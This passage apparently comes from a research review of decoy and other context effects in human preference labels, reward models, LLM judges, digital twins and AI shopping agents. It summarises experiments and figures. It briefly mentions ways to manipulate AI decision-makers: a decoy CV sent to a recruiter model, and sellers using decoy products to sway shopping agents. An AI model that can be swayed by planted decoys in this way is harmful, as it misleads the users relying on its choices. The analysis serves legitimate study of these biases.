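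A reward model can also go wrong because its labels are unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses, as annotators do. On four of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. People did not object in 91% of these swapped trials. Their explanation drew on the rejected response in 21% of all swapped trials and still matched the chosen one in 35%.

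The result suggests that many annotators have only weak preferences between responses, as Slovic would expect. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary system would already have recorded the original label. Wu also did not add an option to the menu or measure whether the annotators would have chosen differently in another setting.

To test the effect of unreliable labels, Wu flipped some of the labels at random in a public data set of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for one model and 33% for the other. The first model's accuracy on unaltered pairs fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points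 with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The damage doesn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If we flip a fifth of the labels at random, the preferred response wins 68% of the time and the gap falls to 0.75, but that response still scores higher.

The smaller gaps matter when developers use the scores to choose between responses. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less this improved on a random pick. With half the labels flipped, there was no improvement, although the reward model's scores for the picked responses kept rising as the number of responses to pick from increased.

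Flipping labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than flipping them on the clearest 30%, which is relevant because decoys also mostly affect close choices. But random flips shrink the gap between two responses and still leave the better one ahead, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. A decoy can put the wrong response ahead because it pushes choices in one direction, so we can't use Wu's thresholds to estimate how many decoys a reward model can tolerate.

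### The missing test for decoys

A search found no tests of decoy or compromise effects in human feedback data. A direct test would need people to compare responses with and without an inferior or extreme alternative on the menu. The closest result comes from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), which reports both effects in GPT models' choices between job candidates rather than in human feedback.

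*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may construct preferences as they label, particularly when a task is ambiguous or involves values. It relies on earlier work in psychology for the influence of irrelevant alternatives. It also suggests that if an annotator prefers one response in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. That is sensible if the contexts are a fair sample, but if three-quarters of the menus happened to contain a decoy for that response, the 75% could reflect the menus more than the annotator's preference.

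The set of responses shown to annotators could distort reward estimates without anyone planning it. Suppose a language model writes several responses to a question, and its detailed responses often contain mistakes while its short ones rarely do. A good detailed response will then often appear beside a similar but flawed one. If annotators see the flawed response as a serious rival, it will take votes from the good one, which will score too low. If they see it as clearly worse, it could act as a decoy and make the good one score too high. We can't assume that these errors cancel out, because their sizes depend on how obvious the mistakes are.

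Developers could test this cheaply by showing some annotators a detailed response and a short one, and showing others the same two plus a copy of the detailed response with an obvious error added. By the earlier calculation, about 480 choices from each group would usually be enough to detect a nine-point shift.

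## What language models and reward models do when an option is added

A standard reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot show a decoy effect when developers use it to compare responses. A new response can change the winner only by scoring highest. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural network model of choice, adds contextual parts, which depend on the other options, to the intrinsic part of an option's score that a standard reward model is limited to.

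The options shown to annotators can still affect a reward model through its training data, if a flawed copy of one response swayed their choices. Adding or removing options later will not reveal this error, because the model's scores do not change.

When a prompt contains all the options, adding one can change how a language model ranks the others, because the model processes each option together with the rest of the text. This can happen when a chatbot recommends a product from a list, or when a language model used as a judge compares several answers at once. Training a chatbot with a reward model doesn't prevent this, since the reward model's fixed scores don't control how the chatbot processes a list.

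### Reading options separately or together

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested both designs in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They mainly studied Jev, an online service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls, which cost about $7.

Jev sorted customer messages by what the customer wanted and news articles by topic. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the wrong label Jev gave the highest probability, which they called the rival. They then added a third label and measured how the odds between the first two changed. The table gives the shifts in log-odds for customer messages where both labels were serious candidates. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction.

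| Added label | Typical size of the shift | Average shift towards the right label |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| The rival in other words | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

The sizes in the table already allow for the variation in Jev's answers from call to call. The averages are much smaller than the typical sizes because the odds moved towards the right label for some texts and away from it for others. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability moved the odds. Still, adding one label seldom changed which label ranked first. It did so in 5–6% of cases for the banking messages, and in 15% when the added label was a rewording of the rival, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated a call.

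A label similar to the rival took probability from the rival, which is a similarity effect. A decoy effect would have moved the odds toward the rival. These labels were not true decoys, because one banking request is not a worse version of another. Rajput and colleagues leave tests with dominated options to later work, so we don't know whether Jev would show a decoy effect.

Adding a reworded version of the rival label produced a result close to the red bus result. The right label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, although Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%. However, the new wording got only about a third of the two versions' combined probability, while two identical buses should split their passengers evenly.

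The shifts grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to move a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call made no measurable difference, so the shifts came from the options listed under a question, not from the other questions in the call.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the shifts. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for the list. The other labels probably help clarify what each one means, for example whether "card delivery" covers a card that is already late. If so, part of Jev's dependence on the menu is useful, as the third view would suggest, though the same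 dependence lets unrelated labels move the odds.

Two smaller models give a clearer comparison between the designs. Kev-4B scores each option separately, like a reward model, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model, receives the whole list in its prompt and assigns a probability to each label.

| System | Typical shift from one added label | Accuracy with 2 options (%) | Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated (%) |
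|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 75 | 58 |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 73 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 55 | 50 |

The accuracy figures cover only the difficult texts. Kev-4B barely shifted, as its design implies, but it lost the most accuracy on long lists. Each extra option is another chance for a wrong label to score highest by mistake. A reward model that picks the best of many responses runs the same risk, even though it satisfies IIA.

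### Early tests with decoys

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested language models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions. The models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or houses described by price and quality rating, with and without a decoy. The table shows how many percentage points the decoy added to the target's share.

| Model family | Dearer target, before tuning | Dearer target, after tuning | Cheaper target, before tuning | Cheaper target, after tuning |
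|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −15 | −2 | −17 | 8 |
| T5 | 2 | −18 | −15 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 24 | −5 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies three biases: the decoy effect, a preference for guaranteed gains, and a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions. Their evidence is weaker for the decoy effect than for the other two. Tuning raised five of the six decoy scores, but only three ended clearly above zero.

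Some of the increase may have nothing to do with decoys. The original GPT-3 model nearly always chose the last option. The researchers showed the options in every order, so a model that always chose the last one would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, a fall of 17 points. The scores of −15 and −17 are therefore about what we would expect from a model that ignored the products. The tuned T5 model, by contrast, chose the more expensive product almost every time when there was no decoy, so the target's share could hardly rise.

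GPT-4 had the largest decoy effect in the study, 38 points when the target was the more expensive option, but only 5 points when it was the cheaper one. The average in Huber and colleagues' original experiment with people was 9 points.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* found a more consistent effect. Kremena Valkanova and Pencho Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing post, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the other had six and three. The decoy had two and five, worse than the first candidate on both. They told the models that the two skills were equally important, and averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates.

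Adding the decoy raised the target's share for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where the effect appeared when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped only if the prompt used the same pronoun, "his" or "her", for the decoy and the target. In a related pattern among human recruiters, male decoys help male candidates more than female ones.

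Valkanova and Yordanov then added a warning that explained the effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it. On average, this made no clear difference. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs and slightly increased it for others. The researchers point out that an applicant could exploit a recruiter susceptible to the effect by sending in a second, weaker CV under another name.

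Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, studied ratings instead of choices. They asked 540 people and nine language models to rate articles about COVID-19 treatments for credibility on a five-point scale. The target article contained misinformation. The decoy was a more obviously false article on the same subject, and in the control condition an ordinary article replaced it.

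People's average rating of the target hardly changed on any of the three topics, although many participants never opened the decoy. The language models were more easily influenced when the prompt also contained their ratings from earlier searches. GPT-4o's average rating of the target then rose on all three topics, for example from 3.02 to 3.51. If we leave out two Claude models whose published averages duplicate those of a Llama model, the target's rating clearly rose in 12 of 21 combinations of model and topic and clearly fell in three. Without the earlier ratings in the prompt, it rose in five and fell in six, so there was no sign of a general decoy effect.

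Even the increases are hard to interpret. Liu and He tested only whether the target's rating rose, not whether it rose more than the correct article's. If a model rates everything more generously beside a very bad article, both ratings will rise, and the reader's choice between the two articles may not change.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for the similarity, decoy and compromise effects, and for the repulsion effect, which is the reverse of the decoy effect. They found all four, but the positions of the third option that produced each effect differed somewhat from those that produce it in people. The options offered also influenced the suggestions and lists of pros and cons that the models wrote, which matters for chatbots that advise people but leave the final choice to them.

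### Digital twins

Reproducing the effects in particular people is a harder test for a language model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. In one of their 19 studies, 501 people and their twins chose between printers, televisions or phone plans. The researchers wrote new product descriptions so that the model could not have seen them in training.

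The decoy made people more likely to choose the target. It had no clear effect on the twins, and the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Making the target the middle option had no clear effect on people overall, though those who took longer to answer chose it more often. It made the twins choose the target less often.

Peng and colleagues call this "hyper-rationality", meaning that the twins behaved like better-informed and more consistent versions of the people they represented. This is plausible, but the results could have other explanations. The twins chose the target much more often than people did across all the menus, which left little room for a decoy to raise the target's share. The fall with the middle option is also ambiguous, because the analysis used the target's share of all choices, which can fall under Luce's rule too.

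The twins also seemed to reproduce well-known results better than new ones. In a famous experiment on organ donation, more people agreed to be donors when they had to opt out than when they had to opt in. With the original wording, the twins showed this effect strongly, but their human counterparts did not. With a less familiar question about green energy, only the humans showed the effect. Peng and colleagues suspect the model had learned the published organ donation result.

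This concern also applies to the decoy tests. The phones described by price and quality closely follow Huber and colleagues' beers, and many marketing articles describe the effect. A model trained on such descriptions might give the expected answer because the problem resembles them. To test how a model handles a new menu, researchers should therefore use unfamiliar products and formats.

### Copying behaviour without copying the reasons

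Training on descriptions of human behaviour is a likely source of such biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, examined how GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 respond to such descriptions in the prompt. In one study, the prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This preference is not evidence of which currency people like better, since 28 is more than 26. Both models still became more willing to accept a sure payment in Tenits than in Tanas.

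In another study, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion before deciding whether to accept gambles. After reading that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.8 times as heavily as gains. It weighed them 1.04 times as heavily after a summary reporting almost no loss aversion, and 1.09 times as heavily with no summary. The models' choices followed the reported findings even though the research presented loss aversion as a bias.

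This result is weaker because the models were told to answer using only the information provided. A model could reasonably take that as a request to answer as the people in the research would. The study also measured the effect of text in a prompt, which may differ from the effect of the same text in training, and it did not test decoys. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model can show a decoy effect because it has read that people do, without any process like the ones that cause the effect in people.

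In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) looked for such a process in 12 newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked the models to choose between a standard and a premium product, and changed the description of the shopping trip rather than adding options. One version might describe the purchase as a treat and the other as a routine replacement. According to a theory by Bordalo, Shleifer and others, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people pay more attention to quality and less to price.

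Every model chose the premium product more often when the description suggested pleasure, and on average its share more than doubled. But when Sun and colleagues varied prices and quality separately, only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes in attention that the theory predicts. They could run this analysis on 10 of the 12 models. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the description, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes made models more sensitive. The researchers infer that the models decide differently from people, but the study had no human participants, so this conclusion depends on the theory being right about people.

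### Agents that shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested shopping agents on menus of three products, none of which was designed as a decoy. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 74 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79 for DeepSeek R1. Being the cheapest raised it by 43 and 51 points, respectively. Being first on the list lowered it by 37 points for DeepSeek R1.

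A decoy is unlikely to change the choice of an agent that almost always buys the product with the highest rating, so a seller would gain more by improving its product's rating than by adding a decoy. Decoys matter more when the agent has no simple rule for choosing between the main products, for example when the ratings are equal or when one product is better and the other is cheaper.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) lists decoys as one of four ways to influence shopping agents. It cites Itzhak and colleagues as evidence that the effect exists and describes their results as consistent with shifts of 20–30% in human choices. Those results do not support a single figure, because the tuned models' scores, including GPT-4's, ranged from −18 to 38 points. A seller would have to test decoys on the particular agent, though that would be cheap.

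### Models as stand-ins for people and as judges

When an option is added to a familiar problem with two numerical attributes, language models' choices often shift in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the model, the product and the format. Models also have sensitivities of their own, such as Jev's response to unrelated labels. Most of the direct decoy tests used older models, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current ones.

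This makes language models unreliable stand-ins for people when a designer wants to estimate a correction. A designer who used GPT-4's answers in Itzhak and colleagues' test to estimate how much a decoy raises the target's share in a short menu would get 38 points for a more expensive product, which is probably far too much. A designer who used the digital twins would make no correction, or even one in the wrong direction. The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the project's 164 outcomes, so they are unlikely to show how much the effect differs between individuals. Models may still help researchers find menus worth testing, as long as the researchers then test those menus on people.

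When a language model acts as a judge, a reward model trained on its verdicts can learn its shifts in preference. The case for keeping these shifts is weaker than for people's shifts, because even if people's shifts are part of their values, a judge's reaction to a flawed answer is not part of any user's values. A judge's shift could still be justified if the other answers contain information, for instance if one exposes a mistake that the judge would otherwise have missed.

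Developers can limit the problem by having the judge compare two answers at a time, so that no third answer is present. Four answers make six pairs, or 12 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments but may be less accurate, as it was with Jev. In Bakshi and colleagues' test of judges shown three answers, the shift caused by a near-copy was small and uncertain. A flawed copy could have a different effect, which developers can measure by giving the judge many pairs of answers with and without a flawed copy added.
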